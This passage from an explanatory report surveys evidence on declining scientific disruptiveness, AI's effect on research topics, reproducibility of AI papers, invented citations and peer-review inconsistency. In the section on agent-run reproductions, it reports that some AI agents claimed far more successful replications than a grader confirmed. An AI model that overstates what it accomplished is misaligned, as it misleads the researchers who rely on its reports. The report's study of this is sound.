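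Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the critics had mostly used a poor database. That database included millions of editorials, obituaries and similar items, 456 "For Dummies" guides, and the Captain Underpants children's books, none of which would normally cite research. Of the 100 papers Holst's team had checked, the database behind the original study contained 48, and it had the references for 45 of those.

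Park and colleagues then excluded all papers without references and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to the original data, they found a fall of 0.082, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their title from calling the missing references "the hidden drivers" of the decline to saying that such errors "can partially drive" it, as listed by their university, VUB in Brussels. VUB nevertheless announced elsewhere that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The softer title fits the evidence better, since some decline remains in the better database.

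*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some use the wording of patents, or how often new companies displace old ones, instead of citations. This is substantial support, but Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors. Many of the studies also apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so the list contains far fewer than 105 independent tests.

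A lower average disruption score does not necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. One study found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Readers now have to find those papers among many more ordinary ones. The score is also a poor guide to individual papers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, is classed as not disruptive. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Jens Newig and colleagues, who argue that high scores in the social sciences mostly reflect renamed ideas, missing citations and groups of researchers who ignore one another.

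Whatever the index measures, language models did not start the decline. Wu and colleagues place the steepest part of it between 1945 and 1990.

### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It left out computer science and mathematics to study people who use AI rather than develop it. A language model classified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI. Most of these used older techniques because the data cover decades before ChatGPT.

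Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Part of this advantage may arise because, if one AI paper is enough to count as an AI user, scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. Even if AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance of having at least one, compared with 2 per cent for a scientist with three. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they compare scientists with similar early careers, but they say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

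To measure the range of topics, they used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects end up close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. The AI papers were also more concentrated on a measure that doesn't depend on the furthest paper. AI use was most common in areas with plenty of data.

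The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" goes beyond this evidence. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, and papers that share a method may well cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of a field. Papers that use telescopes, for example, cover less of physics than papers that don't, but that doesn't show that telescopes reduced the range of topics physicists study.

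Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If ten papers cite a study, they form 45 pairs, and citations within nine of those pairs would give a score of 20 per cent. Scores were 22 per cent lower for follow-up work on AI papers. Some papers that did not cite each other were very similar, so researchers may be duplicating work without knowing it. This is more worrying than the small difference in range, because duplicated work adds to the literature without adding much knowledge.

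Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from 1.1 million papers. AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of sources, meaning that they cited journals that researchers rarely cite together. They were only 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused. The way researchers used AI made a difference:

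| Use of AI | Advantage in unusual combinations | Advantage in new phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing model | 19 points | 2 points |
| Adapting a model to a scientific problem | 12 points | 10 points |

The first column probably overstates the novelty of research that uses AI. A biologist who uses a neural network will often cite both biology and computing journals, and that combination is unusual even if the biology is routine. The result for new phrases is harder to explain away, and it suggests that scientists who adapt a model to their own problem contribute more new concepts than those who use one off the shelf. Neither result contradicts Hao's, since many papers can combine sources in unusual ways and still concentrate on the same few topics.

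### Did science change after ChatGPT?

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Ron Bekkerman and colleagues examined whether trends across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 changed after 2022, without trying to identify who used AI. Most of the trends did not change. Certain words became more common, but the papers' vocabulary did not become less varied, and their use of scientific terms kept rising.

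They measured topic diversity by comparing the scientific terms in random pairs of papers from the same year. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 when they share none. If half of each paper's terms appear equally often in the other and the rest don't appear there at all, the distance is the square root of a half, or 0.71. Two random papers share few terms, so typical values are around 0.98.

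Diversity was nearly flat in mathematics and physics. It appeared to fall in health and life sciences after 2022, but most of the fall disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences, ethics approval and data. In computer science it fell almost steadily, by 0.016 over the decade, and slightly more slowly after 2022 than before. When distances are close to 1, a small fall can mean a large relative increase in what papers share. By the simple calculation above, a fall from 0.98 to 0.964 would mean that the shared portion of two papers rose from about 4 to 7 per cent.

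Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall in computer science to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI. Part of the fall may instead come from longer reference lists, which grew from an average of 682 words to 1,261. The full name of the NeurIPS conference rose from 107th to 15th among the field's most common terms, probably because more papers cite work presented there. The team removed standard phrases only from the biomedical papers, so it is unknown how much of the computer science trend would remain after similar filtering.

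These findings are compatible with Hao's. Hao compares AI papers with other papers, whereas Bekkerman compares all papers in one year with all papers in another. If 0.75 per cent of papers use AI, only about 1.5 per cent of random pairs include one. Even if those pairs were 5 per cent closer, the average distance would fall by less than 0.001, about the normal variation from year to year. AI papers can therefore be narrower than the rest without visibly narrowing science as a whole. That could change as more scientists adopt AI, and three years of data after 2022 are too few to rule out a slow effect.

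### Will researchers use the saved time to think?

Many scientists hope that language models will take over tedious work and leave more time for careful research. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that this may not happen, even if language models make no mistakes and cost nothing.

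In their model, a researcher first spends time finding out how valuable a project is, then drops it or develops it. Development includes work every paper needs, such as making figures, and optional improvements, such as extra experiments. Each improvement adds less value than the one before. The researcher stops when another week on the paper would add less value than an average week spent on the whole cycle of finding and developing projects.

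For example, imagine that successive weeks of improvement add 3, 2, 1.2 and 0.8 units of value. If an average week of research yields 1 unit, the researcher should stop after three weeks. Now a language model speeds up the figures and formatting, and the average week yields 1.5 units. The third week of improvement is no longer worth it, so the researcher stops after two and moves on. The outcome depends on which part of the work becomes faster:

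| What becomes faster | Share of projects published | Development of each paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a project is promising | Falls | Less thorough |
| Work that every paper needs | Rises | Less thorough |
| Optional improvements | May rise or fall | More thorough |

In Duede and colleagues' model, the researcher produces more scientific value per week in all three cases, because that is the reason for moving on sooner. So although they summarise the danger as doing "more, less well", the model predicts thinner papers in two of the cases, not slower science. Any harm to science would come from effects that the researcher ignores, such as the time that reviewers and readers spend on the extra papers, which is why Chu and Evans's argument about limited attention matters here. The model also assumes that universities and journals keep their present rules, which Duede and colleagues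 consider realistic only in the short term.

One of the paper's co-authors, the psychologist Molly Crockett, had already raised a different concern in a 2024 *Nature* article she wrote with the anthropologist Lisa Messeri. They argued that AI tools can create "illusions of understanding", in which scientists believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may mistake an accurate prediction for an explanation. They may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, and may treat a tool's output as neutral although its data and design reflect particular choices. Messeri and Crockett feared that science would become a monoculture with fewer kinds of questions and methods, which would make it more vulnerable to error.

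Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical example of the first illusion. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted planetary movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to the planets' orbits. The Sun-centred model was about equally accurate, and it won because it gave a much simpler explanation. A modern scientist with a very flexible AI model might likewise keep improving the predictions of a mistaken theory.

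Bekkerman's results are the best available evidence against the monoculture concern, since they show no general narrowing of topics after 2022. They don't address the rest of the argument, because a field can study many topics with the same method, and a text can contain plenty of scientific terms even if its author misunderstands the subject. Detecting an illusion of understanding would require comparing what scientists think they can explain with what they can actually explain, with and without AI.

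### What about research on language models?

Nobody appears to have applied these measures specifically to research on language models. The closest studies cover AI as a whole, and they disagree. One study listed by Wu and colleagues used citations to score 646,100 AI papers and found that disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose until the data ended in 2019. Another, which judged papers by their content and covered the years up to 2023, found a decline. AI patents also became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020.

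The citation result makes sense for the early years of deep learning, when researchers adopted new methods and stopped citing older ones. But the data end before GPT-3 and so miss nearly all the work on scaling. Citations are also counted over five years, so a paper from 2022 will not have a complete score until 2027.

In Bekkerman's list of common computer science terms, "language model" rose from 970th place in 2015 to 28th in 2025, and "large language models" went from outside the top 1,000 to 21st, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th and "image processing" from 133rd to 491st. Computer scientists have clearly moved towards language models, but the list cannot show whether they are testing many different ideas about them or repeating a few. A better test would be to measure the distances between language-model papers alone, year by year and without their reference lists.

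## Do the claims in AI papers hold up when checked?

Some claims in AI papers hold up well when other researchers check them, but many reported improvements shrink or disappear when methods are tested under the same conditions. There is no reliable estimate of how often claims hold up overall, because thorough checks take so much work that they cover only a few papers.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many research groups applied reinforcement learning to small open models and reported large gains on mathematics tests. In one of the most careful checks of claims in AI papers, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models under a single protocol.

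The original results were hard to compare. On the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, some groups averaged 64 runs and others reported a single one. Groups also used different scoring programs and capped answers at anywhere from 3,000 to about 32,000 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same program on the same type of rented machine, using the best settings they found for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones.

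### What a 30-question test can show

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported that changing only the seed produced a standard deviation in scores of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 15-point figure may describe the gap between the best and worst runs, because the largest standard deviation in their main results for AIME 2024 is 8.9 points.

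Swings this large are unsurprising on such a short test. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of a single run is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 points. A model that gets nine questions right could therefore have a true success rate from about 14 to 46 per cent.

Repeating the test removes only part of this error. DeepSeek's smallest model averaged 28.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 1.5 points. But the model might have scored differently on another set of 30 questions, which adds an error of nearly 7 points that repeating the test doesn't reduce. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this second error, because the hard questions are the same for both. But if we tested two identical copies of this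 model once each, the gap between their scores would still have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, or about two questions.

Scores also depended on the equipment. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, and its AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between them, even though they averaged several runs on each.

### Which gains vanished?

The table shows average scores for DeepSeek's smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and for four models that other groups made from it with reinforcement learning. The 2025 exam is the better test because it was newer, so its questions were less likely to be in the models' training data.

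| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model, without further training | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They also found none for STILL-3 or Light-R1, a larger model. They judged that FastCuRL had mostly adapted to the older tests, and that only DeepScaleR had made solid gains on all the tests.

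This verdict is a little too harsh. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the new models' scores lie within the range of the original model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. From their figures, STILL-3's gain of 6 points on the 2024 exam works out to about 2.6 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. Its gain of 1.7 points on the 2025 exam could easily be chance. FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on the 2025 exam is about 2.3 times its standard error, and it also improved on several other tests. At least some of the gains were real, though often narrower than the original reports suggested.

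Other gains held up easily when checked. Open Reasoner Zero, which another group trained from a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 19.7 and 15.7 per cent on the two exams, while the developer's own chat version of the same starting model scored 12.3 and 7.3 per cent. Training on worked solutions written by a stronger model raised OpenThinker2's scores to 53.0 and 41.0 per cent, far higher than chance could explain. However, OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on three tests that its announcement had left out.

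These results show that a research group can honestly report a gain of several points on a short test even when its method did not improve the model. They are weak evidence about reinforcement learning at large companies, which use far bigger models and much more compute.

### The contest to replace AdamW

A similar problem affects research on optimizers, the rules for changing a model's parameters after each training step. Most developers use AdamW, a variant of the Adam method mentioned earlier, and researchers have proposed many replacements. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and tuned each optimizer extensively.

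Some of the newer methods did beat AdamW. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS reached a clearly lower loss than the rest, and D-Muon did well in every setting. Pagliardini co-invented AdEMAMix, so outside confirmation would be welcome. The team has published its code so that others can try to reproduce the results.

Other methods had only a temporary advantage. In short runs with a model of 124 million parameters and fairly large batches, nearly every alternative beat AdamW. A group that tested only such runs could have reported almost any of them as an improvement. In longer runs, AdamW caught up with several rivals. At 720 million parameters, the optimizer SOAP led AdamW up to the training length that Hoffmann's rule recommends, then fell behind. Lion and Signum, which had beaten AdamW on a smaller model with large batches, also did poorly at this size. Sophia became unstable in long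 runs with small batches.

The ranking also depended on settings unrelated to the new idea. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW under settings common in public training code. In a similar experiment, Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall further by the end of training, removed an extra term from the loss, and increased weight decay, which keeps parameters small by shrinking them slightly at each step. AdamW then beat SOAP. Weight decay also explains most of the difference between D-Muon and the original Muon, which did not apply it to most parameters.

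Melis had found the same problem with tuning in language-model papers before 2018. But the comparison is also good news for incremental research, because two or three small changes to the standard method passed a demanding test. All the models were small by commercial standards, so these changes might lose their advantage at larger scales.

### Can random guessing match careful training?

Researchers normally judge a new post-training method by comparing it with existing ones. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried a much cruder method. They created up to 5,000 copies of a pre-trained model and changed each copy's parameters slightly at random. They tested every copy on some practice problems and kept the best 50. Those 50 copies then vote on each new question, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

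Gan and Isola found that randomly guessing changes to a pre-trained model's parameters often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. This is surprising because random guessing would be expected to fail with billions of parameters. The result held for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tests of mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pre-trained model is surrounded by many slightly different models, each better at some particular task. The method fails without pre-training and adds little to very small models.

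The comparison was unequal because random search took a vote over 50 answers to each test question, while the standard methods used one answer. Voting helps almost any model. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. With 50 votes, the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong one about 5, so the vote is nearly always right even though a single attempt usually fails.

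Gan and Isola disclose this and let the other methods vote too. With voting, the standard methods reached about 79 per cent on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Random search had reached 70 per cent in a very quick run, though with fewer copies than in the main experiments. It did substantially worse when it used only its single best copy. Training one model on the group's answers recovered much of the benefit. A small model that scored 58.8 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, scored 76.4 with voting and 74.9 after this extra training.

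Part of the gain was also superficial. For a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the gain came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Gan and Isola found that formatting also accounted for a large part of the gain from standard reinforcement learning.

Gan and Isola's experiment weakens any paper whose main evidence is that a new algorithm improved a pre-trained model on a familiar test, because almost any search might have done so. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in 2001, when they found that random guessing could solve some of the benchmarks of the time and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. Gan and Isola's experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is useless. They present random search as a way of studying pre-trained models,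 and doubt that it can teach a model skills far beyond those it already has.

### How often do papers test for chance?

The re-tests described so far covered a few dozen methods. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024), Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York examined more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024, most of them highly cited. De Wynter used a language model, GPT-4o, to record whether each work contained features such as statistical tests. Its labels matched de Wynter's own about 92 per cent of the time on samples of 100 papers for each feature.

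Of these works, 57 per cent claimed state-of-the-art results, meaning better than any previous method. Only about a quarter of those included statistical tests, a smaller share than among papers that made no such claim. Chance can easily produce a lead on a short test, so without statistical tests readers often cannot tell whether the new method is better. Bean's review found a similar gap among papers that introduce benchmarks.

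De Wynter also noticed that researchers who claimed language models can reason often had other language models grade the answers, while those who denied it usually relied on people. Between 2023 and 2024, papers claiming state-of-the-art results became less likely to include statistical tests and less likely to release code or data. Sections on limitations became much more common in 2022, when the main language-processing conferences began to require them, and then held steady. This suggests that conferences can change at least what authors write in their papers.

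The survey measures only whether a feature is present. A paper can include a meaningless statistical test, and a large effect on a large test set may be convincing without one. The survey also looked at highly cited papers, so its figures may not apply to less cited ones.

### Counting errors with a language model

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. They asked it only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and numbers that differ between the text and a table. They then ran GPT-5 a second time to try to remove false alarms.

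| Venue | Earliest papers checked | Mistakes per paper | Mistakes per paper in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 2018 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 2022–2023 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Bianchi and colleagues then checked 316 of the alleged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. To estimate how many mistakes GPT-5 missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them. If both rates hold for NeurIPS papers in 2025, the true average is 5.9 × 0.83 / 0.6, or about 8 mistakes per paper. That is a rough guess, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

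Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. Human checkers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. GPT-5 classed 76 as substantive, and 62 were on both lists. One paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of examples when it had about 300,000. In a 2020 paper on control theory, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

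Longer files may explain part of the rise in mistakes over time, because NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the same file as the paper only in 2024. The number of mistakes still rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. That increase could reflect more careless work or more equations and numbers per page, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Authors could remove many of these mistakes before submitting, since a check cost less than 50 cents and about three-quarters of the corrections GPT-5 proposed were right.

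### Invented citations

Language models introduce some of the mistakes themselves. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, looked up the references in more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It found more than 100 references, in at least 53 papers, that did not match any real publication (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Some had invented titles and authors, including a "John Smith" and a "Jane Doe". In others, a model had apparently started from a real paper and added authors or altered the title. The false references remained even though at least three reviewers had read each paper.

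GPTZero profits from concern about such errors, but its staff checked every case by hand, and anyone can easily check whether a reference exists. The NeurIPS board replied that about 1.1 per cent of papers had such references and that the papers' findings were not necessarily invalid. An author might have asked a chatbot to format a real reference and failed to notice that it changed the details. The board is right that a bad reference does not refute an experiment, but such a reference does show that nobody checked that part of the paper carefully, which is a reason to look harder at the rest.

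### Thousands of reproductions in 19 days

A reader can spot a wrong formula in a paper, but has to run the experiment again to find out whether the main result is repeatable. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv tried to organise such reruns for an entire conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the AI agents that did most of the work, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper.

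Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports on an event, held from 15 July to 2 August, in which 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers and published 6,816 records of their attempts. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 per cent; 266 papers, or 12 per cent, reproduced fully.

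The 23 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds. The organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If every claim were true and agents wrongly rejected just 2 per cent of them, about 28 per cent of papers would have at least one rejected claim. Agents did not test every claim, and their real error rate is unknown, but the example shows that even a low error rate can leave many sound papers with a rejected claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications.

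Limited resources caused other problems. Hugging Face gave the first 750 participants who asked $20 each in computing credit, which covers little of the computing needed to train a language model, so many participants ran much smaller experiments. In an extreme case, JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* is a record about a paper on training models to handle long texts. The participant gave ten mathematics problems to a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that it solved three, which has no bearing on the paper's claim.

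The exercise did find real faults. Abid describes a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code minimised a different loss from the one in its equations. In another case, meaningless tokens added to lengthen short texts had distorted the scores. Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. Nobody would have had time to check so many papers by hand, so even an unreliable search was useful for deciding where to look.

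### Why an agent's failure does not refute a paper

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled experiment, shows how often attempts to reproduce a result fail because of the agent rather than the paper. It chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set in advance one result to reproduce from each, how close an agent had to get, and a generous limit on computing time. Four agents each tried every paper once. Another language model graded the attempts from the logs and output files, not from the agents' own reports.

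| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Even with everything available, the best agent failed on most papers, and most of these failures were clearly the agents' fault. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's figures. In others it ran the wrong experiment or could not install the software. Few of the failed attempts ran out of resources, since they used an average of only 29 per cent of the computing time allowed. People have done much better, though on a different set of papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64 per cent, without using the authors' code.

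In 76 attempts, an agent ran the right experiment properly and still missed the published number. In each case, the paper might be wrong, the agent might have made a subtle mistake, or differences in random seed and hardware might explain the gap, as they did for Hochlehnert's models. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell which, because no person repeated the experiments on the same machines.

A single failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it when the agent often fails on sound papers too. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent can reproduce 40 per cent of those but none of the 20 unsound ones. It will fail on 48 sound papers and 20 unsound ones, so a failure raises the chance that a paper is unsound only from 20 to 29 per cent. An expert team that could reproduce 95 per cent of the sound papers would fail on only 4 sound papers, so its failure would raise the chance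 to 83 per cent.

Agents' own claims of success are also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the four agents, claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, likewise found that agents can replicate such papers, but that a prompt alone does not reliably make them check whether the evidence supports the claim. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of the cost, so stronger agents may already do considerably better.

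### Are papers becoming easier to reproduce?

The most encouraging evidence is that authors now release their code and data more often. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with both code and data rose from 11 to 64 per cent over that period. The rise began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so a broader change in researchers' habits probably contributed.

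The study estimates from these figures that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent. The estimate applies success rates from an earlier, much smaller project to the 56,800 papers, which nobody re-ran. In that project, researchers reproduced 86 per cent of papers that shared code and data but 33 per cent of those that shared data alone. For 2024, the 64 per cent of papers that shared both contribute 0.64 × 0.86, or 55 percentage points, and papers that shared less contribute the other 9.

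The direction of the change is convincing, but the exact figures depend on old success rates still holding. When few authors shared code, those who did may have been unusually careful. Now that sharing is normal, more of the released code may be incomplete or hard to run, and 86 per cent would then be too high. Code is at least widely available. Salunkhe's agents found that about 77 per cent of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers whose materials an automated check could verify had released it.

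In a survey of highly cited work on language models, De Wynter reports that openness declined between 2023 and 2024 among papers claiming the state of the art. Openness could still be spreading through AI research as a whole while falling in the part that attracts most attention.

A reproducible paper may still be wrong. Rerunning its code repeats any badly tuned baseline, 30-question test or error in reasoning. Sharing code and models is useful mainly because others can change those choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues could show that some gains were illusory only because the groups concerned had published their models.

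### A place to publish refutations

Researchers who find a serious fault in a published paper often have nowhere prominent to report it. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that conferences such as NeurIPS review and publish criticism of earlier papers in a separate track. Schaeffer also led the critique of emergent abilities described earlier.

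Journals can retract a paper or attach a correction, but the largest AI conferences generally leave this to the authors, who rarely withdraw anything. Criticism then ends up on blogs and social media. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who discovered that the inventors of a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, believing the field would not value a paper about it. They also cite Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The paper introducing it has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

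An award does not guarantee that a paper's claims hold up. In 2022, a paper claiming that a method of condensing training data also protects privacy won an outstanding-paper award at ICML. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove.

Under the proposal, a critique would have to be rigorous, address a central claim rather than a detail, and help readers correct their understanding. Reviewers would favour critiques of influential work. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. The track would also accept critiques of papers whose experiments reproduce perfectly but don't support their conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of predictions that language models will rapidly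 degrade as they train on machine-written text. Those predictions assumed that developers would train each new model only on the previous one's output and discard all human writing.

One objection to the change is that conferences already accept good critiques. One that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques are harder to get through review, because many reviewers don't care about the work under attack and a few have a stake in it. They admit that this rests largely on anecdotes and personal experience. Several of them write critiques, so they would benefit from the change. NeurIPS set a precedent with its track for datasets and benchmarks, which it created because researchers had too little incentive to publish that kind of work.

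A more serious concern is that refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that declared a defence against deceptive images ineffective, then had to revise the claim after finding errors in its own experiments. Agents make this risk much larger. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists a $500 prize for the best falsification, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. A refutations track would need expert reviewers, who are already in short supply, and a strict standard of evidence for such submissions.

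## Do publication incentives reward thin and fashionable work?

Publication incentives probably reward thin work. A researcher who splits a year's effort into several small papers may collect more acceptances than one who writes a single thorough paper, because reviewers often disagree and authors can send a rejected paper to another conference. The incentives may also reward fashionable topics, but there is less evidence for that.

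### One thorough paper or four thin ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher can write either one thorough paper or four thin ones in a year, and that conferences accept the thorough paper half the time and each thin paper a quarter of the time. In a single round of submissions, the thorough paper would average 0.5 acceptances and the four thin papers would average 1 in total (4 × 0.25).

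Resubmitting rejected papers widens the gap. The thorough paper has a 0.5³, or 0.125, probability of being rejected by three conferences, so its chance of acceptance is about 0.9. Each thin paper has a 0.75³, or 0.42, probability of three rejections, so the four thin papers average about 2.3 acceptances in total.

| Conferences tried | Acceptances, one thorough paper | Acceptances, four thin papers | Submissions to review, thorough | Submissions to review, thin |
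|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 1.75 | 9.25 |

By the third round the thin papers have also taken more than five times as much reviewing, and other people do that work.

The thin papers have an advantage only because reviewers sometimes accept them and employers count every acceptance equally. If reviewers always recognised and rejected thin papers, writing four would produce no acceptances. Employers could also remove the advantage that thin papers have after three rounds by valuing an accepted thorough paper at more than 2.6 times an accepted thin one.

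Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) write in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance as evidence that a paper is good. Peiris describes a similar pressure on senior scientists. A large grant pays for many students, who produce more papers and citations to show at the next funding review. The supervisor no longer has to think hard about each idea, because a student can try it out, and the resulting papers are often incremental. Neither work estimates how much an extra acceptance helps a career, so the evidence for this career incentive is the experience of people who work within the system.

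The example explains thin work better than fashionable work. A popular topic would help an author if it made papers quicker to write, for instance because benchmarks and code already exist, or if it improved their chances with reviewers. If it raised the acceptance rate of thin papers from 25 to 30 per cent, the expected number of first-round acceptances among the four papers would rise from 1 to 1.2. The machine learning researcher Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, says that most reviewers read a paper quickly and rely on their own incomplete knowledge of related work, which could favour familiar subjects. The "complexity premium" that Diaz-Rodriguez describes would also favour large models. But these are arguments about how reviewers might behave, not measurements of what they accept. Computer scientists may also have moved to language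 models because the subject is promising.

### How much depends on the choice of reviewers?

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9 per cent. Both committees rejected most papers, so much of their agreement was on rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted about half. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers at random, where a second committee would accept only a quarter of the first one's choices. The real committees therefore agreed on accepted papers about twice as often as they would have by chance.

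The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of them. The rate falls to 16.0 per cent if we count as agreement any case where a committee had marked its decision as open to change. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the second committee again accepted only about half of the papers the first had accepted.

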